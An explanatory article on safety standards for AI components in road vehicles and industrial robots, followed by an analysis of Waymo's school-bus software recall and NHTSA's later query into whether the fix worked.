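ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls a module that a supplier develops without a particular car in mind a "safety element out of context". Under its procedure, the supplier records its assumptions about the car and develops the module to fit them. The company that integrates the module then has to check those assumptions against the actual car. If the supplier assumed that the planner can handle data 0.3 s old and it can't, somebody has to change the module or the car.

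ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function isn't good enough, such as a network missing a pedestrian while all its hardware and software work as designed. It calls for verification of the integrated system as well as of sensing, planning and actuation. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, developers derive an AI component's safety requirements from those of the system around it, then argue from evidence that the component meets them.

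UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the complete product is acceptably safe. The developer must update the argument when the product changes. An independent assessor examines the argument, but finding a gap in it does not supply the missing evidence.

ISO 10218:2025 divides the safety work for industrial robots between two parties. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator, who combines the robot with tools, sensors and a workplace. The integrator has to assess the risks of the complete application, because an arm that is safe carrying a cardboard box may be dangerous carrying a knife.

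The EU Machinery Regulation, a binding law that applies from January 2027, covers factory robots but generally not cars. The manufacturer of the finished machine must assess its risks and declare that it meets the regulation's requirements, while a supplier of partly completed machinery must provide instructions for building it in safely. Software that performs a safety function can itself count as a safety component. If a safety component's behaviour evolves through machine learning, an outside body must take part in the assessment, although it's debatable whether this includes a network that no longer learns after delivery.

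Under the regulation, anyone who modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way its manufacturer didn't plan takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or raises a risk, so that the machine needs further protection. A new perception network could be such a change. To find out, the installer has to know how the planner will react to the new network's errors.

In all these documents, the main responsibility lies with the integrator, who puts the complete system together. The supplier has to state its assumptions and the assessor has to examine the argument, but the integrator has to show that the modules match. None of the documents specifies how large a perception error a given planner must tolerate, so the integrator has to work that out, with little guidance. *Controlling interactions between components*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University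 of York, calls for sufficient confidence that engineers have found and dealt with unsafe interactions between components, but it lists only "To be determined" under approaches for demonstrating this.

### Waymo's school-bus update

Waymo operates its own robotaxis and decides when to update their software, so it doesn't have to deal with a supplier who won't share information. An update still caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes an older feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this behaviour until the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on too early.

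The planner seems to have depended on tendencies of the old prediction method, though the report doesn't establish that. The new predictions may have been less accurate, or more accurate in a way that exposed a rule that had always been wrong. Waymo changed the software so that keeping out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying stopped, and the same release improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways.

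According to the report, Waymo validated the change and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of no collisions and 12 related citations, the last from 14 November, during the rollout.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA opened this one because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

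#### Counting incidents before and after

A majority of incidents after the remedy doesn't by itself show that the update failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year, two thirds would have happened after the remedy, although the monthly number would have fallen from 5 to fewer than 2. To judge the update, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. The public can't check the number of incidents because the agency marked the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a news blog's account of the filing.

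The published counts measure different things. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. Bot Mutiny notes that the agency's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district. A citation requires somebody to record the car and report it. Waymo's period without citations, which also included the summer holidays, may therefore mean the cars improved, fewer people reported them, or both.

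A low overall accident rate also doesn't show whether an update fixed a specific fault. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so that figure would barely change whether the update worked or not.

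#### An incident with a person in the loop

Incidents after the update may also have other causes. In one, recorded on video, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

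The car in this incident stopped correctly, then moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer, which differs from the behaviour in the recall report. Somebody counting passed buses would record a failure of the update, but somebody checking whether the software still drives on to get out of a bus's way might not. The NTSB's account is preliminary, gives no probable cause, and doesn't explain why the software needed a person's answer. NHTSA wants to identify the causes of the incidents that occurred after the remedy, so it will have to examine each one.

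#### Tests with real buses

Waymo also tested its software with real school buses. A man quoted in an Oregon Legislature document provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he said.

One hundred correct stops in a row would show only that the cars fail at fewer than 3% of buses, at 95% confidence. Such a test also takes place in a parking lot, without the passing traffic that surrounded the car on 12 January.

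The Austin district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure they would obey the law, Axios reported. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. The 12 January incident happened during a morning pick-up in Austin, so at least one car was still driving there at that time of day.
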